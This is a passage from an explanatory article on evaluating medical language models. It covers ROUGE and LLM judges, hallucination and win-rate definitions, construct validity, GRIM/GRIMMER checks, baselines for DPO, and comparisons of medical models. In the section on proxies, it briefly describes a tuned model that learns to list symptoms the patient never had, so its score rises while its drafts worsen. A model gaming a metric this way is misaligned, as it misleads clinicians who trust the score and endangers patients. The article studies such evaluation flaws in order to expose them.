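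The mix-up matters in medical coding because many codes are rare, and a macro average gives each of them as much weight as a common one. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), a repeat study of leading models on hospital records, found that all of them struggled with rare codes. It also found that earlier researchers had calculated macro F1 badly, and that correcting the calculation doubled the score. Comparing a new model's corrected score with an old model's published score would therefore have shown a large improvement caused by the change in calculation.

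### Text-overlap scores and what replaced them

Researchers have long used ROUGE to score summaries and other free text. ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how much of a model's wording matches a reference text written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps.

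Suppose the reference is "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin", because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and the model writes "do take ibuprofen with warfarin". Five of the six reference words appear in the model's text, so ROUGE-1 recall is 0.83. Three of the five reference word pairs appear, so ROUGE-2 recall is 0.60. Every word the model wrote is in the reference, so ROUGE-1 precision is 1.00. Some researchers remove common words such as "do", "not" and "with" before scoring. That makes the two texts identical, so the dangerous advice gets a perfect score on every version of ROUGE.

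Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE and found that most of the scores were impossible to reproduce because authors routinely left out the settings. Many had also used software that calculated ROUGE incorrectly. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that 62.6% of those using ROUGE also gave no details of the implementation. Across all 110 papers, there were 283 different names for automatic metrics, which the reviewers grouped into 38 families, and in 76.9% of cases the papers gave no reason for the choice of metric.

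The settings also affect how well ROUGE matches human opinion. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) describes an experiment that tried many combinations of settings on summaries from 2004. One version of ROUGE-2 was among the scores that agreed best with human assessments. Authors who use a different version cannot justify it by citing such a result.

Since then, many researchers have moved from word overlap to LLM judges. A judge can detect a missing "not", but its score depends on even more settings. *AllSummedUp* (2025), a French project that compares metrics for summaries, cites evidence that adding a single space to a prompt can noticeably change a model's output. It also warns that nobody can repeat the scoring if a company withdraws the model. Anyone with the texts and settings can recalculate a ROUGE score.

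The same ambiguity affects newer scores for AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 60 and crashes on 20, its success rate is 60% if every attempt counts, or 75% if only finished attempts count. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports an audit of 50 popular software repositories for building and testing agents. Differences in reporting rules changed success rates by up to 24.6 percentage points, and none of the repositories showed failed or skipped attempts beside the headline score.

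### Shared names for different qualities

Human ratings have had this problem for decades. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people judged computer-generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of one quality, and used 204 names for those qualities. The reviewers used the definitions and questions to work out what raters had judged, and counted only 71 distinct qualities.

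"Fluency" had 15 meanings, including grammatical correctness, readability and resemblance to human writing, alone or in combination. "Readability" had 10. "Accuracy" usually meant that the text matched the data the program had been given, though a medical reader might take it to mean that the text is true. The authors gave no definition in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and in 311 they didn't print the question that raters answered.

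The count of 71 is approximate. Even after revising their instructions twice, the reviewers agreed poorly on which quality an evaluation had measured, partly because the papers gave so little information. This poor agreement supports their complaint better than the exact count does. Their work later contributed to *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which authors record what they asked raters to do. Naming has since improved. Nearly all the papers that Mei and colleagues coded named the qualities that raters judged, but only about half explained why they had chosen those qualities.

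### Hallucination rates, win rates and safety scores

Studies of chatbots now often report a "hallucination rate", but they define hallucination in conflicting ways. Croxford and colleagues found that rubrics for clinical summaries use "hallucination" for information that doesn't follow from the source material, such as the patient's record. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) separates this from factual hallucination, where the output contradicts verifiable facts. It also describes TruthfulQA, a narrower test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions.

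The same sentence can be correct under one of these definitions and an error under another. If a record wrongly lists a patient's weight as 70 kg and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to the record but false. If the summary adds that smoking raises the risk of stroke, which the record doesn't mention, that addition is unfaithful even though it is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that researchers always state what they take as the truth and which source takes priority when two conflict. Researchers studying summaries would then have to say whether they check a stated weight against the record or against the patient's real weight.

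A hallucination rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose a model writes 20 summaries of 10 sentences each, and raters find 8 unsupported sentences spread over 6 summaries. The hallucination rate is 4% of sentences or 30% of summaries. If 5 of the 8 sentences are true statements of general medical knowledge and the other 3 are false, the rate of false sentences is 1.5%. According to Croxford and colleagues, Med-HALT, a medical test for hallucination, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a quarter of a point for each wrong one, and averages the results. A model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones scores 0.50, which is not a hallucination rate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the lack of a common definition makes it extremely difficult to compare hallucination rates fairly between models.

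A "win rate" is the share of comparisons in which a rater prefers one model's output, so it depends on the opponent and the rater. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's answer to one from their largest SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues, testing DPO on summaries, asked GPT-4 to choose between the model's summary and one written by a person. Readers can't infer from a 60% win rate in the first study how the model would do in the second. Studies also differ in how they count ties. If a model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 35, its win rate is 45% if ties count as losses, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 56% if ties are left out. The model looks worse than its rival by the first method and better by the other two.

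"Safety score" is the vaguest of the three names. In the clinical rubrics that Croxford and colleagues reviewed, questions about harm cover whether a text could hurt a patient or reflects bias, and whether its information is inaccurate or poorly applied. Ouyang and colleagues measured toxic language, among other things. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues noted that other developers let crowdworkers decide what "harmless" meant. An answer that politely recommended an overdose would pass a test for toxic language. A crowdworker might judge a chatbot harmless when it refused to discuss chest pain, even though a patient who needed an ambulance could die as a result.

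### From exam marks to clinical reasoning

A score can have a clear formula and the right name and still support much less than its authors claim. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the benchmarks, which came from leading computer science conferences between 2018 and 2024.

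The experts found a definition of the ability being tested in 78.2% of the papers, but 47.8% of those definitions were disputed, so about six in ten benchmarks had no definition or a disputed one. Harmlessness was one of the disputed terms. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In 53.4% of the papers, the authors gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did. This was a low standard, since an argument that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence.

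These figures describe computer science research, because the review left out specialist venues such as medical journals. The coding was also far from perfect, with chance-corrected agreement averaging 0.52 when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers. The broad pattern would hold despite a fair amount of coding error, but a difference of a few percentage points might not.

GSM8K, one of the review's examples, is a benchmark of school mathematics problems that use basic arithmetic. Its developers described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are more doubtful about treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can fail one for reasons unrelated to logic.

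Medical exam scores can be mislabelled in the same way. If a model answers 90% of licensing questions correctly, it is good at answering such questions. To call the result "clinical reasoning", researchers would have to show that the questions require the same skills as a consultation. A typical question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, along with a short list of possible answers. A patient might write only that they have had heartburn since lunch, and the doctor has to think of a heart attack, ask about sweating and arm pain, and decide whether the patient can wait. Choosing "myocardial infarction" from five options tests only part of that work.

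Licensing boards have a better reason to use written questions, because their candidates have also trained with patients under supervision and the written exam is only one of several requirements. A language model can pass the exam without any of the other skills that a human who passes usually has. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are easy to score but can be gamed and rarely resemble real use. They add that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer, and exam accuracy does not measure this.

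Exam results can still help rule models out, because a model that fails the examination probably lacks knowledge that a doctor needs. A passing score is much weaker evidence that a model is fit for medical use.

### What it takes to justify a proxy

Researchers can't follow patients for years before publishing each result, so they can reasonably use proxies, as medicine often does. Doctors treat high blood pressure, which most patients can't feel, because trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. A proxy is acceptable when someone has shown that it is linked to the outcome that matters.

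Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, wrote that he knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a text is in the real world. It predicted this poorly in a student project he described, and the few earlier studies he knew of hadn't found good correlations either. Schmidtová and colleagues recorded 634 uses of automatic metrics, and researchers justified only five of them by saying that the metric correlates with human judgement.

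Human judgement is often a proxy too. Croxford and colleagues write that many rubrics for clinical text come with too little detail about their development for readers to assess their validity, and that researchers often built them for a single project with one evaluator. If a metric agrees with such a rubric, it has only been shown to match another unproven measure.

To show that a proxy is linked to an outcome, a team has to measure both on the same outputs. Reiter mentions a suitable setting, in which a computer drafts consultation summaries and doctors correct them before release. The team could score each draft with the proposed metric, then record how many minutes the doctor spent correcting it and how many serious errors remained. If drafts with better scores reliably took less time to correct and had fewer serious errors left, there would be some reason to trust the metric for that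 task.

The link has to hold for individual drafts as well as for averages. A metric might rank five models correctly and still be useless for identifying which of one model's summaries is dangerous. The team should also check that the metric isn't just tracking something else. For example, comparing drafts of similar length would help rule out length as the explanation. The team should then repeat the test in another hospital, because a metric that works for short consultations may fail for patients with long, contradictory records.

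Preference tuning can also change how well a metric tracks quality. For example, an untuned model's drafts may need fewer corrections when they mention more of the patient's symptoms. If developers then reward the model for mentioning symptoms, it may learn to list as many as it can, including some the patient never had. The score would rise while the drafts got worse. Evidence collected before tuning therefore doesn't show that the metric is still valid afterwards, and the team has to measure again, on the tuned model's drafts, whether higher scores go with fewer corrections.

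## Checking reported averages and spreads for impossible values

A paper can choose the right metric and label it correctly but still report a value that no set of ratings could produce. Readers can catch many of these values with a calculator, without the raw data. Raters usually give whole numbers on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, so only certain averages and spreads are possible.

### Averages that whole numbers can't produce

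Suppose a physician scores 20 chatbot answers from 1 to 5, in whole points, and the paper reports an average of 4.13. The scores must add up to a whole number. A total of 82 gives an average of 4.10 and a total of 83 gives 4.15, so 4.13 is impossible. This check, called the GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"), tests whether any whole-number total, divided by the number of ratings, rounds to the reported average.

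Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the test and tried it on 260 recent psychology articles for *The GRIM Test* (2017). Only 71 contained averages that the test could check. Of those, 36 appeared to have at least one impossible average, and 16 had several. Heathers has since published a free book on such checks, *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (2025).

GRIM also works on percentages. If a paper reports that a model answered 83.7% of 150 questions correctly, something is wrong, because 125 correct answers make 83.3% and 126 make 84.0%.

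A failed test may only mean that the reader has the wrong number of ratings. If three physicians each scored the 20 answers, there were 60 ratings, and a total of 248 gives an average of 4.13. If the team left out five answers without saying so, there were 15 ratings, and a total of 62 also gives 4.13. With two physicians and 40 ratings, a total of 165 gives exactly 4.125, which some software rounds to 4.13 and some to 4.12. Questionnaires also need care because a score that averages three questions moves in steps of a third of a point.

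The GRIM test loses power as the number of ratings grows. An average with two decimals has 100 possible endings, from .00 to .99, and 20 ratings can produce only 20 of them, so a made-up average would fail about four times in five. With 80 ratings it would fail about one time in five, and with 100 or more every ending is possible, so GRIM can't rule anything out. The median paper in the audit by Mei and colleagues had 170 rated outputs, which is too many for the test. The clinical decision support studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed are better candidates, with medians of 22 outputs and 2 raters. A percentage with one decimal can be tested only if it is based on fewer than 1,000 questions.

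A passed test is weak evidence of honesty at any sample size. Anyone who invents 20 ratings and averages them correctly will pass.

### Standard deviations that don't fit the average

Jordan Anaya extended GRIM to standard deviations in 2016 by simulating an enormous number of samples, and called the result GRIMMER. Allard, in *Analytic-GRIMMER*, later showed that simple algebra does the same job. If $n$ ratings $x_i$ have the average $m$ and the standard deviation $s$, the usual formula for the standard deviation can be rearranged to give

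$$\sum x_i^2 = (n-1)\,s^2 + n\,m^2$$

The left side is a sum of squared whole numbers, so it must be a whole number. It must also be odd or even to match the sum of the ratings, because squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even.

Suppose 20 whole-number ratings have a reported average of 4.15 and a standard deviation of 0.90. The average passes GRIM because the ratings can total 83. The term $n\,m^2$ is 83²/20, or 344.45. The standard deviation before rounding was between 0.895 and 0.905, so $(n-1)\,s^2$ is between 15.22 and 15.56. The squares of the ratings must therefore add up to between 359.67 and 360.01, and the only whole number in that range is 360. But the sum of whole numbers and the sum of their squares must be both odd or both even. Since 83 is odd and 360 is even, the two published figures can't both be right. The nearest standard deviations that would fit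 are 0.88 and 0.93.

Allard ran the test on about 11 million combinations of average, standard deviation and sample size, with samples of 5 to 50. GRIM ruled out 76% of them, and the extra steps ruled out another 12%, half of those that remained.

The free software package scrutiny can test every row of a table at once. Its documentation, scrutiny's *GRIMMER*, explains that users have to enter averages as text, because a computer that stores 4.10 as a number drops the final zero, which shows that the average was rounded to two decimals. If a value fails, the software can test neighbouring values to see whether an error in the last digit would explain the failure. If a paper gives only the total number of participants, the software can try different ways of dividing them into two groups. The documentation also warns of a bug in the setting for scales with several questions, so users should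 check which version they have.

### The largest and smallest possible spread

A cruder check works for any number of ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with a given average are most spread out when they are all 1s and 5s. They are least spread out when they all fall on the two whole numbers on either side of the average. For an average of 4.6, the extreme cases are 90% 5s with 10% 1s, and 60% 5s with 40% 4s. In general,

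$$\sqrt{f(1-f)} \;\le\; \text{standard deviation} \;\le\; \sqrt{(m-a)(b-m)}$$

$m$ is the average, $f$ is the part of it after the decimal point, and $a$ and $b$ are the bottom and top of the scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, an average of 4.6 gives a standard deviation between √(0.6 × 0.4), about 0.49, and √(3.6 × 0.4), or 1.2. Most software applies a correction for small samples that raises both limits slightly, to 0.50 and 1.23 with 20 ratings.

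The upper limit on the spread is highest, at 2, when the average is in the middle of the scale, and falls to zero at both ends. Heathers and colleagues plotted every possible combination of average and spread for ten ratings on a five-point scale, and the points formed an umbrella shape. *Under My Umbrella* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the psychology society SIPS, presented a simple formula for this shape that works for other sample sizes.

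Heathers also found an impossible standard deviation in a published paper. *Contagion or restitution?* (Gino, Gu and Zhong, 2009) reports an average guilt rating of 4.61 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.64. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 1.19, as shown in a statistics blog post, *The data are on a 1-5 scale, the mean is 4.61* (2024).

The blogger considered several causes. Someone may have typed 4.61 instead of 3.61 and then used the wrong figure in later calculations, which would explain why other statistics in the paper agree with it. The average and standard deviation may come from different versions of the data, before and after the team excluded some participants. Someone may also have deliberately raised the average to get a significant result. A commenter suggested that the scale really ran from 1 to 7. The printed numbers are compatible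 with all four explanations.

### What a number after "±" can stand for

Suppose a paper gives a chatbot's average rating as "4.6 ± 0.1" on the same scale. The 0.1 can't be the standard deviation of individual ratings, because whole-number ratings that average 4.6 have a standard deviation of at least 0.49. Often it is a standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings.

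Suppose 50 answers received 36 fives, 9 fours, 4 threes and a two. The average is 4.60, the standard deviation is 0.73, and the standard error is 0.73/√50, or 0.10. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.20 on either side of the average. A team could correctly print "± 0.73", "± 0.10" or "± 0.20", as long as it explained which measure it was using.

A reader can test the guess that 0.1 is a standard error by calculating the standard deviation it implies. With 50 ratings, the standard deviation would be about 0.7, which is possible. With 1,000 ratings, it would be about 3.2, or 1.6 if 0.1 was rounded up from 0.05. Both are above the limit of 1.2, so the 0.1 would need another explanation.

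One innocent explanation is that the team averaged the raters' scores for each answer before calculating the standard deviation. If ten physicians score each answer, these averages need not be whole numbers and might all lie between 4.4 and 4.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The team could also have averaged each physician's ratings and reported the spread between physicians. Three physicians with averages of 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 have a standard deviation of 0.1, which measures how much they differ in strictness, not how much the answers differ in quality.

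A mislabelled standard error does the most damage when other researchers reuse it. *Standard deviation, standard error, whatever* (2020), another post on the same blog, is about the retraction of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. The meta-analysts had mistaken one study's standard errors for standard deviations.

The mistake can greatly distort a meta-analysis, which usually gives more weight to more precise studies, in proportion to one over the square of the standard error. If the researchers took 0.10 for the standard deviation of the 50 ratings above, they would calculate a standard error of 0.014 and give the study 50 times the weight it should have. The mistake also inflates Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size that divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. If two chatbots differ by 0.2 points, d is a modest 0.27 with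 the right standard deviation and a very large 2.0 with the wrong one.

### The uncertainty of an accuracy score

An answer that is either right or wrong is a rating on a scale with only two values, 0 and 1. The upper and lower limits then coincide, so the accuracy alone determines the spread. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 85% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 90%. The formula treats the questions as a random sample of all those the researchers might have asked.

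Some papers report a result like "85.1% ± 0.2" for a 200-question test. A standard error of 0.2 points would require about 32,000 questions, so the 0.2 can only describe the spread across repeated runs on the same questions. For example, if the model got 85.0% in four runs and one more question right in a fifth, for 85.5%, the average is 85.1% and the standard deviation is 0.2.

The spread between runs is worth reporting because chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so a doctor who asks the same question twice may get different answers. But it doesn't show how well the model would do on other questions. A reader who mistakes "± 0.2" for the full uncertainty will think that another model that scored 86% is clearly better, when a new set of 200 questions could easily reverse the order.

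A spread of zero can also be legitimate. Under deterministic decoding, the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeated runs give the same answers, apart from small technical variations. A result of "85.0% ± 0.0" is therefore expected, although the "± 0.0" adds no information.

When two models answer the same questions, readers can't work out the standard error of the difference between their scores from the two percentages alone. They also need to know how many questions only one of the models got right. Suppose model A gets 85% of the 200 questions right and model B gets 88%. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 3.4 points. On shared questions, if B alone was right on 13 and A alone on 7, the standard error is 2.2 points, which is still too large to show that B is better.

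### Whether impossible numbers reveal fraud

GRIM became well known partly because investigators used such tests on suspect papers, so readers may take a failed test as a sign of fabrication. In a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) checked whether it is one. He compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar unretracted papers from the same journals and years.

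| Measure | Retracted papers | Comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
| Averages that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Pairs of average and standard deviation that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Statistical tests with a small error in the reported p-value | 5.87% | 9.27% |
| Median effect size (Cohen's d, ignoring its sign) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

GRIM and GRIMMER did no better than chance at separating the two groups. Mistakes in p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, were rarer in the retracted papers. Crone suggests that people who fabricate data may take extra care with their reporting.

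The test of GRIM has a weakness because authors seldom reported the size of each group, so Crone estimated it by dividing the number of participants by the number of groups. A correct average usually fails GRIM if the group size is wrong. The 98% pass rate therefore implies either that most of the estimates were right or that the groups were so large that almost any average would pass, in which case the comparison is a poor test of GRIM. Only 11 of the 103 papers with testable figures contained a GRIM error, compared with about half of the papers that Brown and Heathers tested.

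Effect size worked much better. Fabricated effects tended to be too large, and Crone cites an experiment by Hartgerink and colleagues (2019) with a similar result. They asked researchers to invent data, and unusually large effects were among the best signs of fabrication. But when Crone compared individual retracted papers with their own comparison papers, effects were significantly larger in only 19 of 36 cases. He ran this test only on retracted papers, so it is unknown how often it would flag a sound one.

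An unusually large effect in a study of a tuned model is a reason to look more closely. The first thing to rule out is a standard error mislabelled as a standard deviation, since that alone can turn a Cohen's d of 0.27 into 2.0. A weak baseline can also produce a large effect, even when the arithmetic is correct.

### Using language models to find mistakes

Checks like GRIM cover a small part of what can go wrong in a paper. Language models can check for many more kinds of mistake. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, faulty proofs and text that contradicted a table, and a second copy removed false alarms from the list. The researchers told both copies to ignore matters of opinion, such as whether a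 paper was original.

The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, with a standard error of 0.04. The 0.04 can't be a standard deviation, because whole-number counts with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.47. Multiplying the standard error by √2,500 gives a standard deviation of about 2. Of the mistakes, 54.0% were in mathematics or formulas, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables or figures, and 5.3% in cross-references. Most were minor. A more serious one was describing a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as containing 30 million.

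The researchers manually checked 316 of the detected mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. At that rate, about 3.9 of the 4.66 mistakes detected per paper are real. The sample came from 60 papers in which the checker had found at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision may differ in the rest. The researchers who confirmed the mistakes had also built the checker.

To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the mistakes. If it misses real mistakes as often as planted ones, the true average would be about 6.5 per paper. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the reported average is more likely too low than too high.

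The number of mistakes per paper at the NeurIPS conference also rose, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. To check whether longer appendices had caused this, the researchers repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each paper and still found an increase. These rates may not apply to papers in medical journals, which contain far fewer formulas.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested newer systems on psychology, a field closer to clinical research. With the help of Anthropic's Claude, he planted ten errors in each of ten papers, ranging from wrong statistics to unjustified claims about causes. He gave the papers to seven general models, five of them in two configurations, and to two commercial reviewing tools. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. For example, he removed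 the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated.

The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. The standard error for 71 out of 100 is about 4.5 points, so small differences between systems could easily be due to chance. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, because they missed different ones.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without it, readers can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and published the one that worked, but no system flagged the omission. These systems have more trouble detecting missing details than wrong ones, which is a problem for research on language models because Mei and colleagues found that the typical paper leaves out more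 than half of the details about its human raters.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Many of the comments that matched no planted error may still have been right, since the original papers had faults of their own, but someone has to read them all to find out. The model costs about 30 cents per paper, so the reader's time is by far the larger expense.

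### A retracted paper on generative AI

In April 2026, the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a paper on how using generative AI affects people's confidence in their work. The paper's sole author, Sarah Baldeo, runs a consulting firm for AI and neuroscience. She reported that 1,923 adults from the United States and Canada did work-like tasks with AI. The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, issued a press release, and *Time* covered the study.

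Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that Sandra Grinschgl, a psychologist at the University of Bern, later noticed that the bars in one chart didn't match the percentages printed on them. She and two colleagues, Ian Hussey and Malte Elson, then went through the paper with INSPECT-SR, a checklist that Hussey had helped create.

INSPECT-SR is a tool for deciding whether to trust a randomised controlled trial before including it in a review of the evidence. According to bayesma's *INSPECT-SR*, the documentation of a program that implements it, the checklist has 21 items. Three concern notices such as retractions, five the conduct and oversight of the trial, two the text and publication details, and eleven the results. Checks for impossible statistics belong in the last group. Reviewers don't need proof of deliberate wrongdoing, according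 to Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*. As the tool's developers explain in *INSPECT-SR*, a trial can be untrustworthy because of misconduct or because of an honest but critical error. Baldeo called her study descriptive and exploratory, so the critics were using the tool outside its original purpose, but most of its questions make sense for any study with human participants.

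Grinschgl wrote on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, that the results "appear to be mathematically impossible". GRIM can't detect errors in two-decimal averages over 1,923 people, but limits on standard deviations apply to samples of any size. The critics also found no statement of ethical approval, and they doubted that an online study could have recruited about 600 senior leaders and executives. Hussey pointed out that the title referred to executive function and cognitive harm, but the study had measured neither. Others discovered that one of the cited papers didn't exist, and Craig Stark, its supposed author, confirmed this.

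Baldeo answered several of these points. She gave the journal proof that a Canadian ethics board had approved the study, and the editor-in-chief called the missing statement an oversight. She attributed the mismatched bars to a rendering error and supplied a corrected figure. She said she had meant to cite a different paper with the same first author as the nonexistent one. She also wrote that her study made no claims about causes or cognitive decline. Elson found it implausible that she had brain scans for a third of the participants, as she had claimed on social media, and she replied that the scans were separate from the paper and irrelevant to it.

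Most of these replies concerned things that she could fix by adding a document or replacing a figure, but checking the impossible statistics required the data. Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reported on 14 September that the journal's editors asked for the data and Baldeo refused to share them. The journal retracted the paper. Without the data, the editors could not tell whether the statistics came from a slip in a table or from data that never existed, and the refusal alone does not prove that anyone invented anything.

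## Missing baselines and contaminated test data

Even when a paper's numbers are all possible and correctly labelled, the improvement it credits to preference tuning can still have come from something else. Suppose a hospital team uses DPO to tune a small model on pairs of replies to patients, then tests it on 1,000 new messages. Physicians accept 78% of the tuned model's replies and 70% of the original model's. The team might attribute all 8 points to DPO. These invented results for other baselines would change that conclusion.

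| Baseline | Replies accepted | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompt chosen as carefully as the tuned model's | 75% | A better prompt would have produced the gain |
| Original model after SFT on the preferred replies | 77% | Any training on good examples would have produced it |
| Original model, best of five replies | 77% | The model could already write such replies, but not reliably |
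| Current general model | 85% | A ready-made model does better |
| Staff who answer the messages now | 80% | The present arrangement does better |

### What each baseline rules out

A team that works with its tuned model for weeks learns which prompt wording suits it, but may not put the same effort into finding wording that suits the original model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that several teams had improved with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model scored much worse on mathematics problems in its official chat format than on the same problems in plain text. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to its original plain-text score.

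A raw base model, which only continues text, is an especially weak baseline. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that gave a wrong option and then explained why that option was wrong, as a textbook might. A scoring program that checks only the first letter would count this as a failure of reasoning. For DPO, the fairer baseline is the model the team started from, which has normally been through SFT.

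DPO also shows the model thousands of good replies from the hospital, and the model might learn as much by imitating them. To test this, the team would run SFT on the preferred replies with the same amount of computing and try as many settings as it tried for DPO. If DPO still performs better, the comparison between good and bad replies probably helped. A test in which only one model gets the local data can't show whether the training method made the difference. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a small classifier trained on a hospital's own patient requests sorted them better than two much larger language models that had never seen such requests. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was asymmetric.

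Sampling several answers tests whether tuning taught the model anything new or only made it more consistent. A model that writes a good reply 40% of the time will write at least one good reply in five independent attempts 92% of the time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, made this comparison for DeepScaleR, a model trained with reinforcement learning. On a mathematics exam, DeepScaleR beat the model it was trained from by 9.0 points when each had one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points when each had ten attempts and one correct answer was enough. Another model, s1.1, was trained with SFT on worked solutions, and its lead over its original model grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points.

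Researchers can use an exam's answer key to pick the right answer out of ten, but a hospital has no such key. Its version of this baseline needs a reward model, a vote or a person to choose the reply, and the team should also count the resources this takes.

Comparing the tuned model with a current general model and with the present staff shows whether the gain is useful, but not what caused it. In the example, DPO improved the model, but the hospital would do better to rely on its own staff, and better still to use the general model.

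Models should be compared with the people who do the job, working as they normally do. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 local cases, and the physicians who rated the answers didn't know the source of each one. Many papers instead copy a human score from earlier work. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used such scores for three medical tests. The best model beat the experts by 7.7 points on American licensing questions and trailed them by 6.2 points on MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams. Whether a model reaches "expert level" therefore depends on the exam, and neither exam measures how well staff answer messages.

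### Medical models against the models they came from

By 2024, developers were routinely making "medical" models by training general models further on medical articles and textbooks. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven of these language models with the general models they came from. The same comparison would work for a DPO study, although this further training isn't preference tuning.

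The researchers used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each model and each set, they tried 110 combinations of prompt format and example questions on separate validation questions, then used the best combination on the test. They also resampled the test questions 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models, and counted a win only if the interval excluded zero. With three example questions in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. (No whole number of wins out of the 89 comparisons gives 12.1%, so the figure would fail a GRIM test. It fits an average of the seven models' separate win rates.)

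The researchers then repeated the comparison less carefully, using the same models and questions. Without example questions in the prompt, the medical models had won 9.4% of the fair comparisons. That figure rose to 70.5% when the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, gave the general model the same prompt and counted any difference as a win.

Many of the losses were probably due to badly formatted answers rather than gaps in medical knowledge. When the researchers allowed the models to output only an answer letter, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while wins hardly changed, at 11.2%. The ties don't prove that the models were equally good, because some of the tests were small. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which re-examines claimed gains in another area of machine learning, warns against treating a non-significant difference as equivalence.

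Newer medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and scored each by a weighted win rate. On 19 tests with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it is based on. Medical models were more likely to give answers in unexpected formats, and the grading program accepted these when they were correct. But unlike Jeong and colleagues, the researchers did not search for the best prompt for each model.

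Two other results in the same paper are less convincing. In the text, AntAngelMed, another medical model, improves on its general counterpart from 0.517 to 0.552, but in a table the two models score 0.487 and 0.489, which is almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 beat its base model by 0.552 to 0.500, but Warner and colleagues point out that only Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before answering. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of similar size, scored 0.559, though Baichuan-M2 beat it on open-ended tasks by 0.476 to 0.413.

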